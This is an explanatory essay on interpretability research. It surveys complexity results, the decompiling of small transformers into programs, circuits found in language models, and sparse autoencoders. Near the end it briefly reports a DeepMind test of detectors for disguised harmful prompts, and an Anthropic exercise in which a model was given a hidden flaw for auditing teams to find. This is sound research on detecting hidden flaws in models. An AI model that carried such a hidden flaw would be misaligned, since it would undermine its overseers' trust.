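It may be enough to answer particular questions about a network, without writing out the whole rule book. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard such questions are when the inputs and the output are all yes or no. For example, a bank's network might decide on loans from fifty yes-or-no facts about each applicant. An applicant might ask how few facts would have to change to reverse the decision, or whether a few of the facts settle it whatever the others are. There are about 10¹⁵ possible applicants, so a program can't simply try them all.

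The results depend on the type of model. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model and the question.

| Question | Decision tree | Single unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts settle the decision? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
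| How many applicants with these facts would get a loan? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

No fast method is known for any of the entries that aren't marked "fast", and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check but may be very slow to find. For a coNP-complete one, a counterexample is quick to check. The #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and the Σ₂ᵖ-complete one probably stays hard even for a machine that can solve NP-complete problems instantly. (The results for decision trees also cover a slightly more general kind of diagram, and the yes-or-no versions of the first and third questions are the ones with the exact labels.)

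Questions about ReLU networks are hard to answer because these networks can do logic. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(1 − *a*) computes "not *a*", and ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) computes "*a* and *b*". Combining such units can turn any logical formula into a network of about the same size. A fast method for counting the inputs that such a network accepts would therefore also solve the standard hard problem of counting a formula's solutions.

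These results also limit translation. If a fast method could turn every ReLU network with yes-or-no inputs into an ordinary decision tree, we could use it to answer the question about the smallest change quickly, and therefore to solve every NP-complete problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe that is impossible, and if they are right, any general method of translation must sometimes be slow. Even a decision tree can be hard to interpret in some respects, such as finding the smallest set of facts that settles a decision. That set is easier to find for a single unit, but counting is harder, so Barceló and colleagues don't rank the two.

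Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask similar questions about the inside of a network. One is whether some circuit of at most *u* neurons can, by itself, give the same output as the whole network on a given input. This is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty, and many of the hard questions stay hard even if an approximate answer is enough, such as a circuit only somewhat larger than the smallest. It also matters whether the circuit has to match the network on a few known inputs or on all possible ones, which helps explain why circuits that look faithful in an experiment can fail elsewhere.

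Some easier versions of the problem can be solved quickly. One is to find a working circuit that contains at least one neuron it needs, even if others are superfluous. The method is to switch neurons off one at a time. The whole network gives the right output, so if the network with every neuron off doesn't, the output must become wrong at some step. The neurons still on just before that step form a working circuit, and the neuron switched off at that step is one it needs. This takes at most one test per neuron, whereas a network of only a hundred neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets.

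### What the proofs leave open

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works for every network, but the proofs use networks with logical puzzles built into their weights, and training may rarely produce networks like these. Programs routinely solve large NP-complete problems from industry because those problems have structure that the worst cases lack. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that checking the properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, but in the same paper they exactly checked properties of trained networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU units.

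Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. Adolfi and colleagues defend this focus, arguing that too little is known about these problems to justify more favourable assumptions. They also think experiments support it, since current methods of finding circuits often disagree or find circuits that don't match the network. That evidence is weak, because an immature method can fail on an easy problem. Nobody has shown whether the networks people train are usually hard or easy in this sense.

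These theorems apply even to plain networks with a few layers, yes-or-no inputs and no language. Adolfi and colleagues consider them relevant to transformers because transformers contain MLPs, and a method that worked quickly for every transformer would presumably have to work on the MLPs inside it. The same reasoning applies to image classifiers. Language models therefore share this difficulty with other neural networks, which counts against using it as evidence that they are different in kind.

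The theorems are poor at measuring degree, though. Two problems can both be NP-complete even if one takes a second in practice and the other takes a century. Barceló and colleagues found one difference in degree, using a finer theory that treats the number of changed inputs as small. They showed that a question about the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, given limits on the precision of the weights and an unproved assumption of a standard kind. That fits the view that interpretation gets harder as networks grow, but the result concerns only depth and doesn't show how much harder a trained network becomes to interpret.

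Exact translation gives a clearer result on the every-size test. It works for very small ReLU networks but becomes useless well before they reach a thousand units, whatever they were trained on. Digit classifiers and language models are both far beyond that size. Despite the region counts and hardness proofs, a network that has learned something simple can still have a short set of rules, as the automaton for even numbers of 1s shows. Researchers have since recovered short programs from small transformers too, some in RASP, a programming language designed to match what transformers can do.

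## Recovering short programs from small trained networks

The exact rules a trained network follows are usually far too long to read, but a much shorter program may do nearly the same thing in nearly the same way. Researchers train small networks on tasks with known solutions, such as sorting a list, and then try to recover such a program from the weights. Some of these networks are transformers that read strings of symbols, but none is a language model.

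### Decompiling a transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed the programming language RASP in 2021, and in 2023 Lindner and colleagues published a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Turning weights back into a program is like decompiling software, which means recovering readable source code from a finished program. This is harder than compiling because ordinary training produces only weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) attempt it for small transformers of GPT-2's design in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*.

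Their version of the language, D-RASP, starts with two variables at each position in the text: the token and the position's number. *Select* scores each pair of positions. *Aggregate* uses these scores to take a weighted average of a variable over the text so far. An *element-wise operation* applies a function at each position separately, and *project* turns a variable into scores for the next token. Select and aggregate together reproduce attention, and element-wise operations reproduce MLPs.

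The method first rewrites the whole transformer in D-RASP without changing its outputs. A transformer's running vector is a sum, so the program can keep a separate variable for each term. An attention head in the first layer compares two positions, each with a token and a number, so its calculation splits into four select operations (token with token, token with number, number with token, and number with number). The entries of most variables then correspond to particular tokens or positions, which makes them easier to read than neurons. The rewriting is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace the network's normalisation (the rescaling of each vector).

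The resulting program is enormous because the number of variables multiplies with each layer. Each head adds a new version of every variable, and giving every variable its own MLP function then doubles the total. With four heads per layer, two variables become 20 after one layer, 200 after two, 2,000 after three and 20,000 after four. Each head also needs a select operation for every pair of variables, so the fourth layer alone has 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, select operations. The full program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines.

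Huang and colleagues then cut the program down with causal tests. They replace the values that one part of the network sends to another with a constant, and remove the connection if the outputs barely change. Testing every combination of connections would take too long, so they give each connection a gate and train all the gates together. The training minimizes the difference between the original and pruned outputs plus a penalty on the number of open gates. To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, they first remove whole connections between heads and MLPs, then separate paths within the remaining connections, and finally single select operations.

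A heavier penalty gives a shorter but less accurate program. Huang and colleagues try many penalties and keep the shortest program that agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. The program and the network agree on an input only if they make the same prediction at every position that counted in training, so one different token in a long answer means they disagree on that input.

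Finally, they try to replace each remaining table of learned numbers with a simple operation from a library, such as "the two tokens are the same" or "keep only the largest entry". This worked for 34% of the select operations in their published programs, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP functions. A person has to interpret the rest from heat maps, so these programs aren't always code in the ordinary sense. On average, the finished programs gave the same output as their networks on 95% of inputs.

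### Brackets nested up to four deep

One of the tasks uses strings of brackets in which every bracket has a partner and the nesting is never more than four deep. After each symbol, the network has to list everything that may come next, which can be an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a one-layer network has four lines. In words, they are:

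1. Average all the tokens so far with equal weight, which gives the shares of start markers, opening brackets and closing brackets.
2. Apply a function to these three shares.
3. Use the results as scores for an opening bracket, a closing bracket and the end of the string.
4. Turn each score into a yes or a no.

The function in line 2 performs most of the computation. An opening bracket may come next if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of start markers. A closing bracket may come next if opening brackets have the larger share, and the string may end if the two shares are equal.

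Every string has exactly one start marker, so the marker's share is the share of a single token. After "((((", the text has five tokens including the marker, so the opening brackets' share is 4/5 and the marker's is 1/5. The difference between the shares of opening and closing brackets is four times the marker's share, so a fifth opening bracket may not follow. After "(()", the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 1/2 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. Either bracket may follow, but the string may not end. After "()", all three shares are 1/3, so the next symbol may be an opening bracket or the end.

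A human programmer would probably track the depth by adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The network doesn't need a running total because attention can average the whole string in one step. The program also applies to strings of different lengths, whereas an ordinary circuit diagram usually describes only one length. Huang and colleagues inferred the rule for line 2 from the function's outputs on sample inputs, and nobody has proved that the line always follows it.

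They found similar programs for brackets nested up to two deep and up to twelve deep, though opening and closing brackets had unequal weights in the average. For depth three, decompilation failed because they couldn't replace the network's normalisation, even though the network made no mistakes at any length tested. That network had one attention head and vectors of 16 numbers, while the network for depth four had two heads and vectors of 256.

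### Which transformers they could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Length generalisation means performing correctly on inputs longer than any in training. Earlier researchers had conjectured that transformers achieve it on tasks with short RASP programs, so Huang and colleagues expected to decompile only networks that generalised in this way. They counted a network as generalising if it got at least 90% of the longest inputs right. The formal languages in the table are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as the bracket strings.

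| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

The eight successes among the algorithmic tasks include sorting, counting, and copying a string without repeated tokens. The program for finding the most frequent character shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three, which average the tokens and choose the one with the largest share. For a one-layer network on the same task, the program started at 56 lines and ended up equivalent to the three-line one.

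The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and parity (deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s). A two-state finite automaton solves parity perfectly, but the best transformer was right on 93.9% of inputs at the training lengths and 63.2% of the longest ones, and no short program matched it. So even when a task has a short rule, a network trained on the task does not necessarily use it.

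The perfect score on algorithmic tasks is partly a result of selection, because Huang and colleagues trained networks with many settings and kept the one that generalised best on each task. They also trained ten networks on each of the eight tasks that differed only in their random start. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but these weren't always the same networks. On one copying task, all ten generalised and seven could be decompiled, while on another task none generalised and two could be decompiled. On the counting task, only one network generalised and only one could be decompiled. All ten counting networks were the same size, so size can't explain why their results differed.

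The failures might occur because the networks make erratic mistakes on long inputs, which are hard for any short program to match even if the network does something simple on short ones. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest inputs. When they required the program to match the network only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six, but still not the others. So this method can fail to find a short program even for a network that gets nearly every answer right.

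Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. They consider it possible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying without repeats does the same thing as the pairs of attention heads that continue repeated names in language models, but they haven't tested their method on a language model. Their doubt about whole models rests on the variety of the training data, so a network trained on an equally varied mixture of sorting, chess and sensor readings would presumably be just as unlikely to reduce to one simple program.

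### From recurrent networks to Python

In 2024 Michaud and colleagues built MIPS, which turns small recurrent networks into Python code. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can learn a task. It then analyzes the hidden state, the numbers the network carries from one step to the next. If the hidden states fall on a regular grid of points, MIPS labels the points with whole numbers and makes a table showing the new label and output for each combination of label and input. The table resembles the automata that researchers extracted in the 1990s. MIPS then searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and writes the formula as Python.

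To add binary numbers from right to left, a network needs to remember only whether to carry a 1, so two hidden states are enough. If the digits are *a* and *b* and the carry is *c*, the output digit is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and the next carry is 1 when at least two of them are. Adding 011 and 001 this way gives 0 with a carry of 1, then 0 with a carry of 1 again, then 1. The result is 100, or 3 + 1 = 4 in decimal. Huang and colleagues' transformers failed on binary addition, so whether a network learns a readable rule can depend on how well its design suits the task.

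MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. Recurrent networks can learn all 62, so the other 30 also had solutions in network weights, but MIPS didn't turn them into working code. GPT-4, writing code directly, solved 30 of the tasks but missed 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS's main limitation is that it needs hidden states that correspond to whole numbers. If a network stores a continuous quantity, or stores a discrete one irregularly, its hidden states don't form a grid that MIPS can label with whole numbers.

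### Addition on a clock face

Researchers have also worked out some algorithms by hand, most famously for modular addition, in which sums wrap around, as when seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues explained how a one-layer transformer adds numbers when the sums wrap around at 113. It represents each number as a point on a circle and uses trigonometry to add the angles.

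With 12 hours, each hour is an angle of 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The cosine and sine of 240° are −1/2 and −√3/2, and those of 210° are −√3/2 and −1/2. The standard formulas for adding angles give

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = √3/4 − √3/4 = 0,

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = 3/4 + 1/4 = 1.

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is the angle for 3. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 90°. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, directly opposite 3, scores −1.

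The right answer's lead over its neighbours is small, and with 113 numbers on the circle it would be only 0.0015. The network widens the lead by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. For example, on a second 12-hour circle, each hour could move the hand by 150° instead of 30°. The right answer would again score 1, but its neighbours would score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer 2 and the best wrong answer 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five such circles, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounted for about 95% of the variation in its output scores.

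*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similar structure in recurrent networks trained on the same task. But *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that training doesn't always lead to this algorithm. Some networks average the two points on the circle without multiplying any coordinates. The average of the points for 8 and 7 lies in the direction of 225°, halfway between them, and doubling that angle gives 450°, which is 90° again. When two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read, so the network has to rely on its other circles. Which algorithm a network learned depended on the relative strength of its attention and its linear layers. Other networks learned more complicated procedures, or ran several algorithms in parallel.

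Researchers could tell the two algorithms apart only by looking inside the networks. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, one clue was that a small change to either number's point had the same effect on the output scores. One would expect this if the network used only the average of the two points, but not if it multiplied their coordinates.

Even evidence from inside a network may fit more than one program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Sun and Toneva's own experiment is somewhat encouraging. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 networks from each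 program. All the networks were at least 96% accurate. Comparing activations was enough to distinguish the programs, with no interpretation needed. On a scale where 1 means that two programs' activations are indistinguishable, different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while a sorting and a counting program averaged 0.01.

### Three accounts of the same networks

Modular addition belongs to a family of tasks called group operations. A group is a collection of moves that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 rearrangements of five cups. Given two rearrangements, the network has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Researchers have given three explanations of such networks, and the second and third each changed the one before.

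In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed a generalisation of the clock algorithm, in which the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiply the matrices. A rearrangement of five cups, for instance, can be written as a five-by-five matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere. One can test a candidate answer by multiplying the matrices for the two given rearrangements by the matrix that undoes the candidate. The sum of the numbers on the product's diagonal is the number of cups that end up where they started. This is 5 if the candidate is right and at most 3 if it is wrong, because a cup can't move without displacing another. For modular addition, the matrices rotate a circle.

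Stander and colleagues studied networks trained to combine rearrangements of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that responded to sets of rearrangements known as cosets. For example, one coset contains every rearrangement that moves the object in place 2 to place 4. If the first rearrangement is in that coset and the second moves the object in place 4 to place 1, the combined rearrangement must move the object in place 2 to place 1. With five objects, that leaves 24 of the 120 candidates, and further facts of this kind rule out all but the right answer. Stander and colleagues claimed to have reverse engineered the networks completely.

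In 2024 Wu and colleagues argued that both accounts were incomplete and partly combined them. They proposed that the matrices matter because of how each rearrangement shuffles a small set of directions among themselves, and that this shuffling produces the cosets. They tested this explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For rearrangements of five objects, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their networks, in a third of the time needed to check every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

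These networks had one hidden layer and were trained on a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly, but Chughtai's and Stander's teams still disagreed about which algorithm the networks had learned, and both had experimental evidence. It is therefore risky to accept an explanation of a much larger network just because it sounds plausible and passes a few causal tests.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

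Gross and colleagues had introduced this use of proofs earlier in 2024. They studied small transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest. Running such a network on every input proves its accuracy, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding of how it works. Four numbers between 0 and 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

An explanation can shorten the proof. If larger numbers always receive more attention, and the network outputs the number that receives the most, it is enough to check how much more attention each number receives than smaller ones and whether the network copies each number correctly. This requires far fewer checks than there are inputs. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the proof guarantees only a low accuracy, even if the network's actual accuracy is high.

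Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs on networks trained from 151 random starts. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations of the network gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was small leftover errors with no apparent pattern. These errors may mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up in the same direction. They can build up in more places in a network with more layers, so it is doubtful that the method would work on much larger networks.

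### Networks with a few hundred parameters

The strictest tests of understanding so far come from *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers that the non-profit Alignment Research Center released in January 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that the centre believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It has also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432, but has not succeeded.

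For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without generalising from its performance on examples. An estimate is good if it comes as close to the true accuracy as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. This standard is less demanding than a proof, which has to allow for the possibility that the leftover errors all push in the same direction.

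The networks that ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The simplest reads two numbers and has ten parameters. ARC's analysis led to a version with hand-set weights that always gives the right answer. After reading the first number, *x*, its two neurons hold ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*). After reading the second, *y*, they hold ReLU(*y* − *x*) and ReLU(*x* − *y*). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. If *x* is 5 and *y* is 2, the neurons hold 5 and 0, then 0 and 3. The scores are −3 and 3, so the network correctly chooses the second position.

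The trained network works in nearly the same way, but two of its coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. From this difference, ARC calculated that the network should make about one mistake in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

ARC also has a stricter standard, called full understanding, for which it counts the coincidences an explanation relies on. It counts them in bits, with one bit for a fact that had an even chance of being false. The explanation of the ten-parameter network uses 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that are almost equal. The total, 40 bits, is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training needed to find the network, so nothing important seems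 to remain unexplained.

This analysis checks the network's linear regions one at a time, much like an exact translation into rules. ARC wouldn't accept the same approach as an explanation of a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows so quickly with depth that the list of coincidences would soon contain more information than the weights.

The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC explained it by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The 432-parameter network takes ten numbers, has 16 neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many cases to check, so ARC looked for neurons whose function it could recognise. One stores the largest of the numbers before the most recent one, or zero if they are all negative. Others compute the largest number with some position left out. This is useful because leaving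 out a position changes the maximum only if that position held the largest number, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate.

But the hand-built network doesn't show how the trained one works. ARC accounted for five of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections to one another. Its descriptions of the five are approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons become more complicated. Volunteers have since described more of the network's behaviour, but a description of neurons still has to be turned into an estimate of accuracy. ARC says if such an estimate matched random sampling, it would be a major research breakthrough.

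### Why size alone doesn't decide it

The four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character has roughly three million weights, assuming GPT-2's usual proportions, and Huang and colleagues reduced it to a three-line program. ARC couldn't explain an AlgZoo network with 432 parameters. The comparison is a little unfair, because ARC's standard is much stricter. A program that found the second-largest number would agree with the 432-parameter network on 95.3% of inputs, which would meet the 90% threshold without explaining how the network works. Huang and colleagues' programs are better evidence than their agreement scores alone, because pruning derives them from the network's own weights. But they didn't try to meet ARC's standard, and some of their programs might not meet it.

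The results within each study support the same conclusion about size. Transformers of identical size differed in whether they could be decompiled, and only the larger bracket network could be. In most of the successes, the network learned one rule that holds beyond its training examples. A network that has learned a collection of special cases may have no short program to recover. Still, five networks that generalised well to longer strings couldn't be decompiled, so learning a general rule isn't always enough.

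The methods' success also depends on how a network stores its rule. They work best when most connections can be removed without harm, or when hidden states settle on a few distinct values. Most of the transformers that resisted decompilation still needed dense connections even when Huang and colleagues left the normalisation in place. ARC made progress on neurons with few connections and got stuck on the others. Training doesn't reward these structures for their own sake, so a network can solve a simple task in a way that is hard to decompile.

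Some failures may be due more to the language researchers use to describe a network than to the network itself. One of the five formal languages for which decompilation failed requires the network to remember the most recent instruction of a certain kind, and it cannot be expressed in a close relative of D-RASP. The group-operation networks likewise became easier to explain once researchers had a description that combined matrices with cosets. A better language for writing programs might therefore make it possible to interpret some of the networks that now look unreadable.

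The most relevant result for the every-size test is that a transformer trained on strings of symbols can be as readable as a few lines of code, so reading tokens and predicting the next one don't by themselves make a network opaque. Interpretation can also become difficult at a few hundred parameters, as it does in an AlgZoo recurrent network trained only on lists of ten numbers.

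## What has been explained inside language models

Researchers have explained particular behaviours of language models, first in models with two layers and later in commercial ones, but nobody has turned a whole working model into a short program. It is hard to compare how much these explanations cover, because the percentages reported for them measure different things. A circuit may account for 90% of one behaviour that is a tiny part of what the model can do. A list of rules may match the model on most tokens without describing its mechanism.

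### A repeated name and an indirect object

The best-understood mechanism in language models is a pair of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. When a text that has mentioned "Vera Lindqvist" repeats "Vera", the pair supplies "Lindqvist". Suppose each name is one token. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head records in the vector at "Lindqvist" that the previous token was "Vera". Without this record, a head that matched the second "Vera" to the first would attend one position too early. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Vera" gives most of its attention to positions whose record matches the current token. It therefore attends to "Lindqvist" and raises that token's score. The procedure doesn't depend on the particular names, so it also works for pairs that never occurred in training.

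Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in 2021 in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, and Barez and colleagues consider it sufficient for the behaviour in that model. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads appear abruptly during training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence for larger models with MLPs was mostly correlational. Later work suggests that induction heads in such models are parts of wider groups of interacting features, so the two-step account is complete only for one behaviour of a very small network.

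In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied a larger model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and about 124 million parameters. They used sentences such as "When Vera and Omar went to the market, Omar gave a pear to", where the correct next word is "Vera", the indirect object. In their account, some heads detect that "Omar" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a last group, the name movers, attend less to "Omar". The name movers attend to "Vera" instead and copy it. The whole circuit has 26 heads, some of them induction heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured as the difference between the two names' scores. However, they left all the MLPs running, so the circuit explains how the heads divide the work but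 not what the MLPs contribute.

The circuit also contains backups. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name movers, heads that had contributed little before began to copy the name instead. Removing a part and checking whether the behaviour stops is therefore an unreliable way to test whether that part normally produces it. The 87% is also uncertain, because such scores can depend heavily on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed this in 2024 by comparing methods such as replacing activations with averages or with activations from a different prompt.

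Barez and colleagues say that circuits usually account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, though they cite no study for that range. They add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. Even a circuit that scored perfectly on the indirect-object task would cover only one sentence pattern, while GPT-2 small can continue any English text.

### Rules for the next token

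*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) takes the opposite approach and looks for simple rules that match a model's next-token predictions on ordinary text, whatever the behaviour. Each rule keeps some of the last few tokens, ignores the others, and predicts the token that most often followed that pattern in the training data. After "the hungry cat chased the", one rule counts what followed "chased the", and another counts what followed "cat", then any word, then "the". The best-fitting rules gave the same top prediction as the transformer 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia.

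These are high figures for such crude rules, but Nguyen picked the best rule for each context by comparing its predictions with the transformer's. Someone who had only the rules wouldn't know which one to apply. Nguyen acknowledges this and treats the form of a rule as a separate question from why the model would follow it in a given context. The rules are also short only if one leaves out the counts, which come from the whole training set and would fill a table far too long to read. The lower figure for Wikipedia may mean that broader text is harder to reduce to rules, but the two figures come from different models.

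Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for features inside GPT-2 small, rather than for its outputs, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the outputs of the attention layers, then worked out from the weights which earlier words turn each feature on. A typical rule is that a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely. About a hundred rules of this form describe most of the features well.

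Some features also need absence rules, under which a word stops a feature from activating. "Montreal", for instance, may block the rule about English. Attention produces such effects easily because a head's attention always adds up to 100%. Suppose "Toronto" gets 90% of the attention. If "Montreal" then appears and draws nine times as much attention as "Toronto", Toronto's share falls to about 10%. Friedman and colleagues found absence rules in over a quarter of features as early as the first layer. People usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it, so they will tend to miss the words that stop it from activating.

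Absence rules result from how attention works and have nothing to do with text's ability to describe what isn't there. Image transformers use attention too, so these rules aren't evidence that language is special. The number of rules is a more serious obstacle. At a hundred rules per feature, a model with 12 layers and 20,000 features per layer would need 24 million rules, and these would still leave out the MLPs. A model of that size is tiny by present standards.

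### Addition without one algorithm

Arithmetic is a good test because the task has a short description. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found that models with 6 to 70 billion parameters don't use the school method of adding digits from right to left and carrying. They rely on the combined effect of many neurons, each of which applies a partial rule that isn't enough to determine the answer alone. One neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when it has a certain last digit.

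Nikankin and colleagues found that language models get most of their accuracy on simple sums from combinations of heuristics, each favoring answers that fit a pattern. For 47 + 85, suppose one neuron adds a point to every answer from 120 to 139, a second to every answer from 130 to 149, and a third to every answer ending in 2. Then 132 gets three points, while 122 and 142 get two each. They also found that these heuristics already produce most of the correct answers early in training.

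Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a different account in 2025. They reported that three models of similar size represent numbers partly as points on circles and add them using a version of the clock method found in small networks trained on modular addition. The two accounts may be compatible, because a neuron that takes input from a circle with ten positions would respond to sums with a particular last digit. Anthropic's researchers found a mechanism with elements of both accounts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. One group of its features computes the approximate size of a sum, another computes the last digit, and a third combines these results.

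So even when a task has a short rule, the explanation of how a language model does it may be long. Small transformers trained only on parity, which aren't language models, also failed to learn its two-state rule. These cases suggest that a readable program for a whole language model would be longer than the combined textbook methods for everything the model can do.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

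By 2024 researchers could look for features in commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had a dictionary of 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Many features were abstract and easy to name. One was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in text in several languages and in photographs, and when the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge.

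The dictionary was far from complete. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of its 34 million features never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. Amodei says over 30 million features were found, which seems to include the inactive ones. He also thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Sonnet isn't a small model, so if he is right, 12 million would be about 1% of its concepts or less.

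Even though a bigger dictionary might find more concepts, it wouldn't show whether the features are the model's own units. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train two autoencoders on the same data from different random starts, often fewer than half of the features recur. Common, clear features tend to be more stable than rare ones. Some features also fail to activate on examples they should cover. Training penalises active features, so an autoencoder may use one feature where two would be accurate. For example, a feature for cities may stay off for "Paris" if a separate Paris feature is active, so anyone using the cities feature to detect cities would miss Paris without any warning.

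In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a test of whether these features are useful in practice. The task was detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised in ways absent from the training examples. The team compared detectors built from autoencoder features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect even on the disguised prompts, while detectors that used a few features did noticeably worse. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

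Defenders of the method reply that this was the wrong job for it. They say researchers should use a probe when they already know the concept and have labelled examples, and an autoencoder to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Barez and colleagues also recommend this division. Anthropic tried something closer to the second use when it had one team give a model a hidden flaw and other teams look for it. Several teams found the flaw, and according to Amodei, some of them used interpretability tools productively.

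The reply is fair about usefulness. But DeepMind ran the test partly because, if autoencoders recovered the concepts a model really computes with, a few features should generalise at least as well as a probe fitted to particular examples. The exercise with the hidden flaw doesn't show that autoencoders recover those concepts, because a rough and incomplete list of features can still give an investigator a good lead.

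### Tracing one answer

Sparse autoencoders describe activations as a list of features but don't show how one feature leads to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in 2024 with the transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and reproduces its output through a much wider layer in which few features are active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to all layers together. In its cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the running vector at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers can substitute these features for the MLPs and study the resulting replacement model in place of the original.

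The replacement is only approximate, so to study a particular prompt, researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. This makes the outputs match exactly. Each feature's input also becomes a sum in which every earlier feature contributes its activation times a fixed weight. With made-up numbers, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 2 from a Texas feature, 1.5 from a feature for naming capitals and 0.5 from an error node, so an eighth of its input would be unexplained. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions for one output on one prompt.

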